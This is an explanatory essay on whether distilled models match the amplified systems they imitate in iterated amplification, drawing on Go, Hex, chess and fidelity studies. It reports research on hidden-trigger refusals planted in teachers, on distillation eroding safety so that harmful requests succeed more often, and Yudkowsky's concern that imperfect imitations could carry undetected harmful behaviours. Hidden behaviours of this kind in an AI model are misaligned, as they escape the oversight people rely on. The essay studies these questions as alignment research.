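# Whether a fast distilled model can match the amplified system it imitates

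## Amplified systems, distillation and the question of a gap

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI on tasks that no person can do or judge unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train a model to give the combined answer directly, and that model becomes the assistant in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tested it on small algorithmic problems. The method produces a slow system made of many model calls and a fast one that imitates it. Its value depends on how closely the fast system can match the slow one.

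### One question answered twice

One of the 2018 problems illustrates how both systems work. It uses a permutation σ, a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two numbers going to the same place. The problem is to find the number reached after twenty lookups, starting from 5 and looking up each result in turn.

The slow system uses a splitting rule that Christiano and colleagues wrote for this task. Going 2k steps is the same as going k steps twice, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and an odd number of steps needs one more lookup at the end. To go twenty steps from 5, a coordinator has one copy of the model go ten steps from 5. If that copy returns 41, the coordinator has another copy go ten steps from 41, gets 9, and reports 9. If no model could yet do ten steps, each ten would have to split into two fives, each five into two twos and a single lookup, and each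 two into two lookups. The resulting tree has twenty lookups at the bottom, which have to happen in order because each starts from the number the last one returned. Counting only lookups, the tree has a *serial depth* of twenty, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

The fast system receives the same table and the same question and outputs 9, with nothing written in between. That is a *direct answer*.

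Companies already sell trees of model calls. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents and assembles what they find. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found the answer, but a single agent searching one step at a time did not. Multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about 4 times as many. Those figures are for models from mid-2025, but they show why one would want the same answer from a single call. Unlike the number table, which comes with the question, the directors' names have to come from the web, so a student with no search tool can only give the names it learned in training.

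### The amplification loop

The usual shorthand for the method is

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the *amplified system*, Amplify(H, A[n]), a person H works with several copies of A[n], the model after n rounds. *Distillation* means training a fast model, the *student*, on the outputs of a slower or larger system, the *teacher*, so that it gives similar outputs with less computation.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the loop with the question of which of two designs for a public transit system is better. They picked it because the obvious training signals fail. Human judgments of such designs may be far from the best available, and evidence about how a design turned out arrives with a ten-year delay. One round goes like this:

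1. H writes subquestions that would help. Which design is more useful? Which costs less in total? What could go wrong with each?
2. A separate copy of A[n] answers each subquestion.
3. H reads the subanswers and picks a design. This takes value judgments as well as facts, for instance about which risks are acceptable.
4. The developers store the question with H's final answer. After doing this for many questions, they train A[n+1] to predict the final answer from the question alone.
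5. A[n+1] replaces A[n] as H's assistant.

At first the model's answers are random, so H answers only the questions H can answer alone, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. Later rounds build on them. The cost comparison breaks down into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh present against future costs. Construction breaks down further into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Once a model has learned to answer the questions about comparable projects, H can use it to answer the construction question, and the next model learns to answer that question directly. Each round adds a level to the tree, although no round runs more than one level of splitting.

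The work a student must imitate grows quickly with each round. Suppose H always asks three subquestions. The first useful model imitates H working alone. The next imitates H with three copies of that model as assistants, which is four people's work, and the one after that imitates 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people's. The tenth model imitates the work of (3¹⁰ − 1)/2 = 29,524 people, yet producing one of its training answers takes one person and three model calls. Christiano and colleagues describe the end product as an agent that "approximates" (their quotation marks) an exponentially large team of copies of H. These counts assume that each student exactly matches the system it imitates. Any mistakes a student makes carry into the answers used to train the next one.

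The teacher does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues remark that if ten agents together do 10% better than one, the result is still a useful training signal. This makes amplification easier but leaves less room for error in distillation, because a student that falls short of its teacher by a similar amount loses the whole gain from that round.

The 2018 experiments simplified the loop. A hard-coded program stood in for the person, a second network learned to predict that program's choices and took over most of its work, and the steps ran in parallel instead of in separate rounds. The student learned by imitating the amplified system, but Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from that system and train the model to maximise it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the imitating version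 imitative amplification. The question of how good the copy is applies most directly to this version.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned in much the same way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a single network to output two things for any board position: a probability for each move, p, and an estimate v of who will win. In play the program does not simply take the network's favourite move. It runs a tree search, with 1,600 simulated lines of play per move during training. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. The more often the simulations visited a move, the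 higher its search probability, π. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual winner of the game. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network guides the next search, which becomes stronger and gives the network something better to imitate.

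Christiano drew the parallel within days, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The search is an amplified version of the network, and the network learns to "bypass this expensive search process and directly pick good moves". In his scheme, many calls to a question-answering model replace the search.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because iterated amplification has no equivalent of z. A game of Go ends with a winner, and z enters the training loss whether or not the search judged the position well, so every game provides an outside check on the network's mistakes. One commenter under Christiano's post observed that somebody wins a simulated game even when both sides play badly. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the experiments, Christiano and Amodei wrote that AlphaGo Zero's kind of training reinforces a signal that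 already exists, while theirs builds one from scratch. In amplification, only H checks the student's answers, and H may not notice the mistakes.

### The claim under test

Advocates of iterated amplification have made two claims for the distilled model. The first is that it should take about as much compute to run as a conventionally trained model, since it is a learned model like any other and only its training procedure is unusual. This is hard to dispute, because the developers choose the model's size and its training history doesn't add to the compute needed for each answer.

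The other claim is that the student performs about as well as the system it replaces. On this account, AlphaGo Zero's network plays about as well without the search as the program does with it, and a distilled question-answerer should similarly match a tree of calls. Much of this is disputable, and even the Go case fits the claim poorly. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength and the full program at 5,185. The difference in performance between teacher and student on the same questions is called the *distillation gap*.

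The student does not have to reproduce the tree to close the gap. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and they expect the student's procedure to differ from it in general. They count this as a strength, because solving the pieces of a problem in isolation can be much less efficient than solving it whole. In the number table, for example, a student that sees all 64 entries could work out where two steps lead from every number at once, then four steps, then eight, then sixteen. Joining the sixteen-step table to the four-step one gives the answer for twenty steps after five rounds of dependent work instead of twenty, though it takes many more lookups in total.

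The same freedom has a drawback. The student's training data contains questions and final answers but not the intermediate 41, so the student has to find any shortcut itself. Nobody knows whether a shortcut exists for the transit question.

### What "fast" can mean

A modern language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of *layers*. Each layer combines the list at each position with information from other positions, then transforms the result. The model uses the top layer's output, the last *hidden state*, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each run through the layers, called a *forward pass*, produces one token, which the model appends to the text before running again. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that an easy token and a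 very hard one get nearly the same amount of computation.

The word "fast" covers at least three kinds of student, and a gap measured for one of them says little about the others.

A model that answers directly goes from question to answer with no written steps, in one pass if the answer is a single token. All the steps that depend on earlier ones must happen within its layers. The 2018 student worked this way, with six layers for reading the table and three for handling the question, followed by a small network that spelled out the answer. Nine layers might be enough for five rounds of doubling, but it isn't clear that they are enough for twenty lookups in strict sequence.

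In a single call, the model can write out its reasoning as a *chain of thought*, intermediate steps in text that it can read back before it answers. For the number table, it could write down each of the twenty stops. Each token it writes takes another pass through all the layers, with the earlier results available, so the computation gets deeper as the text gets longer, but it also takes more compute. A student that works this way is fast only compared with a tree of many calls.

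A model can do extra sequential work within one call without writing it out. Hao and colleagues fed the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word, as an ordinary model would. Other models repeat some of their layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 3.5 billion parameters with two layers at the bottom, two at the top and a block of four in between that can run any number of times. With 32 repetitions, its 8 distinct layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

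Hidden reasoning can in principle do the same work as written reasoning. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) constructed a looped model that carries out L steps of a computation inside each token it writes, where an unlooped model would need L tokens. They proved that suitable weights exist, assuming that the model's memory already holds the input in the right arrangement. They suspect that such weights would be hard to learn, because ordinary training never supervises the intermediate steps.

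Hidden steps also take time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) counts every extra loop as another full pass through the repeated block, so the waiting time rises in proportion to the number of loops, and in standard implementations so does the memory for stored intermediate values. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tested models of up to a billion parameters with as many as 32 loops and found that the gains from adding loops eventually leveled off, reversed or became unstable.

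Still, hidden reasoning has improved since Hao and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a small and now very old model. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports a looped model with 3 billion parameters that matches written reasoning and takes 2.5 to 6.9 times less time in the thinking phase. The researchers believe it is the first hidden-reasoning method to do so at that size. During training, they gave the model the written steps as targets for its hidden states, which is more help than the 2018 student had.

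## What it means for a student to match its teacher

Papers on distillation usually report that the student scores about as well as the teacher on a benchmark and costs less to run. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) objects to the common conclusion that the student can therefore do whatever the teacher could. Two models with equal scores can still answer individual questions differently, have different confidence in their answers, and behave differently outside the test. This matters for iterated amplification because in the next round H will ask the student things nobody asked the teacher.

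"Match" can mean at least four things here:

- Equal average score. The student gets the same share of questions right as the teacher.
- Agreement answer by answer, or *fidelity*. The student gives the teacher's answer to each question, including the questions the teacher gets wrong.
- Equal worst-case behaviour. The student's most harmful answers are no more harmful than the teacher's, even on rare inputs or inputs that an adversary picks.
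- Agreement on unfamiliar questions. The student still gives the teacher's answers when the questions differ in kind from those in its training set.

Suppose a teacher and two students take a test of ten questions, each with options A to D.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right | Same as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | B | A | | |
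| Teacher | B | D | A | A | A | B | D | C | D | A | 8 | |
| Student P | B | D | A | A | A | B | D | C | D | A | 8 | 10 |
| Student Q | B | A | A | C | A | B | C | C | B | A | 8 | 6 |

Student P gives the same answers as the teacher to all ten questions, including the wrong answers to questions 4 and 9. Student Q gets both of those right but misses 2 and 7, so it also scores 8 out of 10 but agrees with the teacher on only six questions. That is the lowest agreement possible at that score. If the teacher is right on a share p of the questions and the student on a share q, both are right on a share of at least p + q − 1, which here is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

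Suppose question 7 asks for the dose of a medicine and the rest are trivia. Q's average still equals the teacher's, but its worst mistake is much worse. P agreed with the teacher on all ten questions, but that doesn't guarantee it would agree on an eleventh question of a new kind.

Researchers measure fidelity in two main ways. Top-1 agreement is the count in the last column, the share of questions on which the two models have the same favourite answer. The KL divergence compares their probabilities as well:

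KL = Σⱼ pₜ(j) log [pₜ(j) / pₛ(j)]

where pₜ(j) and pₛ(j) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer j. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A teacher that puts 90% on "yes" and a student that puts 51% on it agree on the top answer, but their KL divergence is 0.35.

### Students that could have copied their teachers

The standard experiment on fidelity, in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), used image and text classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. The student often had exactly the same architecture as the teacher. In those cases, the teacher's own weights would make the student a perfect copy, so a lack of capacity could not explain a failure to match. Stanton and colleagues trained the students on the teacher's probabilities, without the true labels.

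The students closely matched their teacher on an easy problem but not on harder ones. In the easy case, the teacher was a five-layer network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it classified about 85% of test digits correctly. Given enough extra images, the student agreed with it on over 99% of the test set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 56-layer student agreed with its 56-layer teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with the most extra synthetic images. Larger image sets and film reviews gave similar results. Some of the teachers in the table are ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

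| Task | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Even these agreement figures overstate how closely the students match their teachers, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this by training other students to copy a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the students trained on its outputs did.

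Doubling the student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher by only two or three percentage points. More varied training images helped a little on the test set but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. The main cause of the disagreement was that students failed to match the teacher even on the data they were trained on. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training data after 300 passes through it, and on only 83% after 5,000 passes.

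One last experiment suggested that the obstacle was *optimisation*, the process that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of the teacher's finished weights and random ones, λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ. With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Weights that would copy the teacher perfectly existed in every case, but training found them only when it started close to them. Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher did not help.

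A student of an amplified system can't start near its teacher's weights, because the teacher has no single set of weights. The developers can start A[n+1] from the weights of A[n], but A[n] is only one component of the teacher.

### When a student beats its teacher

In the two single-teacher rows of the table the student is more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only because it failed to copy. For answers that are numbers, a line of algebra shows how this works. Write y for the truth, t for the teacher's answer, s for the student's, and E for the average over questions:

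E(y − s)² = E(y − t)² + E(t − s)² + 2E[(y − t)(t − s)]

The student's error is the sum of the teacher's error, the imitation error, and a third term, which is negative when the student tends to differ from the teacher in the direction of the truth. If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the last two terms are zero and the student's error equals the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) uses this kind of decomposition to distinguish how well a student copies its teacher from how well it does the task.

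Physicists have seen both effects at once in classifiers that sort jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students with the same networks trained without a teacher. The distilled students made far fewer mistakes on background jets that the teacher correctly rejected and somewhat more on those it wrongly accepted, though never enough to cancel the gain.

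Matching the teacher closely helps when the teacher is much better than the student could become by learning alone, as amplification is meant to make it. It also seems to help when data is scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%.

### Fidelity in language models

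Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of up to 14 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 7 billion. Distillation raised scores, most for the smallest students. Agreement with the teacher's final answers reached 94.5% on one set of simple arithmetic problems, but closer agreement was not associated with better performance. The correlation between the two was statistically indistinguishable from zero on four of the six arithmetic sets and negative on the other two (−0.63 and −0.37).

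They also compared the worked solutions, and again found no significant correlation between a student's performance and how closely its reasoning resembled the teacher's. They mainly used BLEU, which measures word overlap and gives a low score to a correct solution in different words. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the student had learned the teacher's method, though a second measure based on sentence meaning ranked the students almost identically.

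How closely a model that writes text matches its teacher can also depend on whether one compares single tokens or complete responses. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for comparing models one token at a time, and compares complete responses instead. If a student picked the teacher's token 99% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 200-token response in full only about 13% of the time, though many of its other responses might be just as good.

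Top-1 agreement also misses changes in confidence. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied a method that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student writes. At positions where student and teacher agreed on the most likely token both before and after training, the student's probability on that token fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

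A student can learn its teacher's general knowledge and still miss a behaviour that the teacher rarely shows. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger, a few common words scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' written responses to ordinary prompts refused at most 3% of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities over the same ordinary prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%, depending on the model.

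General knowledge transferred more easily. Other teachers had trained on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and their students gained 4.8 points on average whether they learned from responses or from probabilities. The students still averaged only 31%, while the teachers scored 57% and 65%. A planted refusal's failure to spread is good news, but the same mechanism would drop a rare habit that the developers want to keep, such as H's refusal to approve one kind of dangerous design.

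Distillation can also damage a student's existing good behaviour. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three students on harmless instructions and found that harmful requests then succeeded more often on most safety benchmarks. For a Gemma student on one benchmark, the success rate rose by 35.32% when training used the standard chat formatting and by 3.14% without it. These figures compare the student with its own earlier version, so they measure the damage from training, not the student's distance from the teacher.

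Average accuracy can hide differences between a distilled code model and its teacher. Wang cites MetaCompress, a testing method that edits code without changing its behaviour and then checks whether student and teacher still respond alike. It found discrepancies in up to 62% of cases that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) gives a condition under which a student always makes the same decisions as its teacher. The condition applies to a detector that scores each step of a written argument and flags a step as wrong when its score crosses a threshold. If the student's scores never differ from the teacher's by more than 0.05, and none of the teacher's scores comes within 0.1 of the threshold, the two flag exactly the same steps. On unfamiliar material, the student's largest error may grow or the teacher's scores may fall closer to the threshold, and either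 change can break the match. A good average on the training questions doesn't guarantee the condition, which depends on the student's largest error and the teacher's smallest distance from the threshold.

The evidence from reasoning models is less direct. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with instruction-tuned ones that had not learned from a reasoning teacher. Toxic output on harmless prompts was fairly close, at 20.3% against 17.7%, and the distilled models leaked less private information. Stereotyped output more than doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. The distilled models also seldom declined questions about events after their training data ended, though declining would often be right.

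### Yudkowsky's argument about exact imitation

By 2018, people already disagreed about how closely a student must match its teacher for amplification to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a critique of Christiano's scheme, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky found the scheme interesting because imitation might avoid a problem he called X-and-only-X. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A system trained to pass the first test might have such extra behaviors, but an exact copy of a trustworthy person would not, because the person doesn't have them.

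His argument that this advantage is out of reach runs roughly as follows:

1. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person is trustworthy, since it has that person's properties and no others.
2. An inexact imitation is trustworthy only if the inexactness is of a harmless kind. Yudkowsky would accept a copy of Christiano that is just like him but five IQ points dumber. He would not accept a system that merely passes as human, because it could contain anything the judges are unable to detect.
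3. Exact imitation takes all the abilities of the thing imitated, on top of the imitator's own. In general, then, it "is a bigger ask than superior capability".
4. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore have to be smarter than people, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be a superintelligence.
5. The scheme needs this system before it can begin, at a point when nobody has a way to trust it.
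6. If the developers settle for looser imitation so that a weaker system will do, they lose the guarantee that made imitation attractive.

He supports the third premise with two examples. A program needs good moves to beat Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, but to fool a scholar of his games it must choose the moves he would have chosen. And a person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

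A reader who signs as Eli explained that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few, perhaps one, to be indistinguishable from them. On the ten-question test, 405 different answer sheets get exactly eight questions right, and only one of them is the teacher's.

The third premise still combines a logical claim with an empirical one. By definition, an exact copy is as skilled as the original but no more so, and a perfect copy of Shuusaku would win about half its games against him. The empirical question is whether training reaches superior skill before it reaches exact imitation. Stanton and colleagues' single-teacher results favour Yudkowsky, because the students overtook their teachers while disagreeing with them on about one question in seven. Their digit experiment shows that near-exact copying is also possible when the task is easy. Imitation is also easier when the imitator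 is similar to its target, as when one calculator imitates another. The argument is therefore stronger for a network imitating a person than for one imitating a tree of calls to its own predecessor. It keeps some force in the second case because the amplified system has a person at the top of the tree.

### Christiano's replies and what each side needs

Christiano accepted most of this. He agreed that exact imitation would get around X-and-only-X, but he called exact imitation implausible and said his approach does not rely on it. He proposed two other safeguards. In *informed oversight*, a smarter system that can partly see how the weaker one reached its answer checks that answer for hidden side effects. *Reliability* means finding the situations in which a system is likely to behave badly, or showing that there are none. He thought both were hard, and said that a proof that either was impossible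 would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

With those in place, he expected the students to "mess up all over the place". The aim was a setup in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment", and amplification would have to make up for the lost competence.

Yudkowsky's first premise needs fidelity on every input, rare and unfamiliar ones included. No measured student outside toy problems comes near that, and an average agreement of 99.9% would still leave room for a hidden flaw in the remaining 0.1%. His five-IQ-points case is much less demanding. It allows a lower average score and many differences in individual answers, provided that the differences are ordinary mistakes. His doubt is whether any training method produces only ordinary mistakes, and whether the property survives when imperfect copies go on to imitate groups of imperfect copies. (He also set conditions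 on how many human examples the method may use and how much computation.)

Christiano doesn't need the student to match its teacher exactly. For the loop to make progress, A[n+1] must score better on average than A[n], but it can fall somewhat short of Amplify(H, A[n]). For safety, he also needs a limit on its worst-case behaviour. Yudkowsky's harmless-inexactness condition is similar, so the remaining disagreement is over whether oversight and reliability can provide that limit. The refusal results from Mansurov and colleagues and the safety losses in Gemma suggest that ordinary distillation won't provide it on its own.

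Both also require the student to behave well on unfamiliar questions, and the loop makes this harder. In the transit example, a model that has learned to compare construction costs will next have to answer whatever subquestions H writes for a harder problem. Unless the developers also train it on those subquestions, it will see them for the first time when it is working as H's assistant.

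## The gap measured in the 2018 amplification experiment and in board games

In their 2018 experiment, Christiano and colleagues chose each task's training questions so that any subquestion the decomposing program might generate had a reasonable chance of also appearing as a training question. Because the student never had to answer a kind of question it hadn't been trained on, the experiment tests distillation under favourable conditions.

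### Five tasks with known answers

Each task gives the model a set of facts, then asks questions about them. At full size, the five tasks were:

- Permutation powers. This is the number table described earlier, with up to 63 lookups in a row.
- Sequential assignments. Given 64 definitions, each of which sets a variable to a number or computes it from two earlier variables, find the value of one variable.
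- Wildcard search. Given a function that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every six-digit binary string, add up its values over all strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*.
- Shortest path. Given 64 points and 128 one-way links, find the distance from one point to another.
- Union find. Given 64 points joined into eight separate trees, each with one labelled point, find the label in the tree that contains a particular point.

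The program that stood in for the human split each question by one level. For the wildcard pattern, it replaced the first star with 0 and then with 1, queried the model for both subtotals, and added them. The shortest-path rule worked more like a game search. To find the first step of a route, the program got one candidate from the model and a second either from the model or by picking a random neighbour. It checked that both were linked to the starting point, then chose between them using the model's distance estimates. For elementary facts, such as a single lookup or whether two points share a link, the program received the true answer immediately instead of querying the model.

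Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased towards 64 each time the student reached 85% accuracy on its current training answers. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained networks directly on the true answers, again starting with small problems. A third of the test questions were size 64, a third were size 8, and the rest were spread between.

Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than learning from the true answers. It also needed about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, the system called the student and the network that imitated the program between 3 and 10 times each. The student then trained on that answer about 10 times before the system discarded it, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them.

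The students did nearly as well as networks trained on the correct answers, which is good evidence that the loop is stable. This result is weaker evidence about the distillation gap, because the comparison networks had already shown that a model of this kind can learn all five tasks. The experiment had no task that the amplified system could do but the student was too small or too shallow to learn.

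### How errors grow with depth

An appendix reports the accuracy of student and teacher separately for permutation powers, grouped by how many levels of splitting a question needs. Powers of 2 and 3 need one level, powers of 4 to 7 need two, and so on up to powers of 32 to 63, which need five. Christiano and colleagues found two patterns:

- At every depth, the student was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating.
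- The amplified system at depth d + 1 was slightly less accurate than the student at depth d.

The amplified system does not need the student at depth one, because the program can square or cube a permutation with true lookups alone. The system's accuracy there quickly reached 100%. At every greater depth it has to query the student twice in a row, and it normally needs both answers to be right.

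A simple model shows how fast this could add up. Suppose the student loses a fraction ε of its teacher's correct answers at each depth, that its mistakes are independent, and that any mistake ruins the final answer. Write t for the teacher's accuracy and s for the student's:

t₁ = 1, s_d = (1 − ε) t_d, t_{d+1} = s_d²

The student's accuracy at depth d is then (1 − ε) raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1, which is 31 at depth five. If the student loses 1% at each depth, it gets about 73% of the deepest questions right, and if it loses 0.1%, it gets about 97% right. Small distillation gaps can therefore become large over several rounds. Accuracy may be higher in real training, since a student that has found a general method for small powers may apply it to large ones and avoid some of its teacher's mistakes.

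Christiano and colleagues say that the student always scored lower than the amplified system, including on the permutation task, because it was being trained to imitate that system. But a student can score higher than its teacher, as Stanton's image classifiers did.

The appendix also compares the student with a teacher that splits each question only one level deep, not with the whole tree. If the program split every question down to single lookups, it would never get a permutation power wrong, so the student's gap from the whole tree is its entire error rate, including the errors it learned from imperfect teachers.

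Christiano and colleagues list several simplifications in their experiment. A program split the questions into subquestions, so the results don't show whether people can split up interesting questions. All five tasks have answers that a computer can check, whereas amplification is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check. In a realistic setting, somebody would also have to work out which subquestions will come up and train the student on them, which the designers could do in advance in 2018.

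### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

The gap in Go is much larger. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in their final tournament as a separate player that did no search and chose the move it gave the highest probability. It was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. That put it just below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015.

On the Elo scale, a player rated D points below its opponent has an expected score of

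E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A difference of 2,130 points gives 0.0000047, or about five wins in a million games. (The published formula has e in place of 10, which would give about 1 in 200. The paper also equates a 200-point difference with a 75% chance of winning, and that fits base 10.)

The figure of five in a million is only a rough estimate. Elo ratings work well between players of similar strength. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, a gap that predicts a score of 87%, and it won their match by 89 games to 11. Large gaps are hard to measure because the stronger player wins every game. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A player 800 points ahead would win all 100 games more than a third of the time, and a player 1,500 points ahead would nearly always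 do so, so the result hardly distinguishes between the two gaps.

The tournament therefore had to estimate the 2,130-point gap from games involving players of intermediate strength, which assumes that strength is *transitive*: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, cites rock-paper-scissors as a game where this assumption fails completely. Ratings are also biased when programs mostly play relatives of themselves, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to keep the ratings from coming out unrealistically high.

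The 2,130-point gap also overstates how far the network was behind the search it was trained to imitate. That search took about 0.4 seconds per move, while AlphaGo Zero had 5 seconds in the tournament, about twelve times as long, and some of the gap comes from the extra time. The network was still very far behind, but the experiment didn't measure the gap between it and the 0.4-second search.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

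AlphaGo Zero uses a method that Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published in 2017 as Expert Iteration, in which the search is the expert. Hex was among the first games in which this method worked well. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

Hex is convenient for measurement because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 agents by the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the depth and width of the network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. During training, every agent used a search of 64 nodes (positions examined per move). Jones then had snapshots from the 9×9 board play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

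Larger searches made the same snapshot much stronger. More training also made agents much stronger, and either could substitute for the other. Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent cut its computation during play by a factor of about 15 and still play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single node.

If the rate holds throughout, cutting the computation at play by a factor of r takes 10^(log r / log 15) times as much training. An agent would need about 34 times as much training to cut it by a factor of 64, the size of Jones's training search, and about 530 times as much to cut it by a factor of 1,600, the size of AlphaGo Zero's search. Jones measured the rate only in Hex, so the figure of 530 is a guess for Go.

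Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet. Search is therefore the better use of computation for someone who wants a few answers, and training is better for someone who wants billions.

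The rate of exchange comes from a 9×9 board, small enough that the best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at that size, so they had almost nothing left to gain from searching. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work by Neumann and Gros, who found that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports Jones's account of training but doesn't test the rate of exchange.

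### Chess without search

Chess has the most evidence, including the only large experiment in which the student learned from a completely different kind of teacher. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position of 10 million human games from the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

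The largest student had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, it estimated the chance of winning for every legal move and picked the highest. It did not search the opponent's replies, but it needed a separate forward pass for each legal move, typically 20 to 30 per position.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method, with and without search. The ratings below come from one tournament, and the last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the difference.

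| Fast player | Rating | Slow player | Rating | Difference | Expected score of fast player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, top move of the network | 1777 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 693 | 1.8% |
| Leela, top move of the network | 2292 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 566 | 3.7% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | Stockfish 16, its teacher | 2711 | 412 | 8.5% |

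All three fast players lose heavily to the slow ones, though by much smaller margins than in Go. The transformer loses by the smallest margin, but several details of the experiment affect that margin.

The gap depends on Stockfish's thinking time. Given 1.5 seconds for the whole position, roughly the total it had spent on the separate moves, Stockfish reached a rating of 2,935, which is 636 points above the student. The student also had help from Stockfish. It couldn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, so it sometimes failed to make progress in won positions and drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the student's top moves whenever both models rated the position as almost certainly won. Without that help, the gap would probably be larger.

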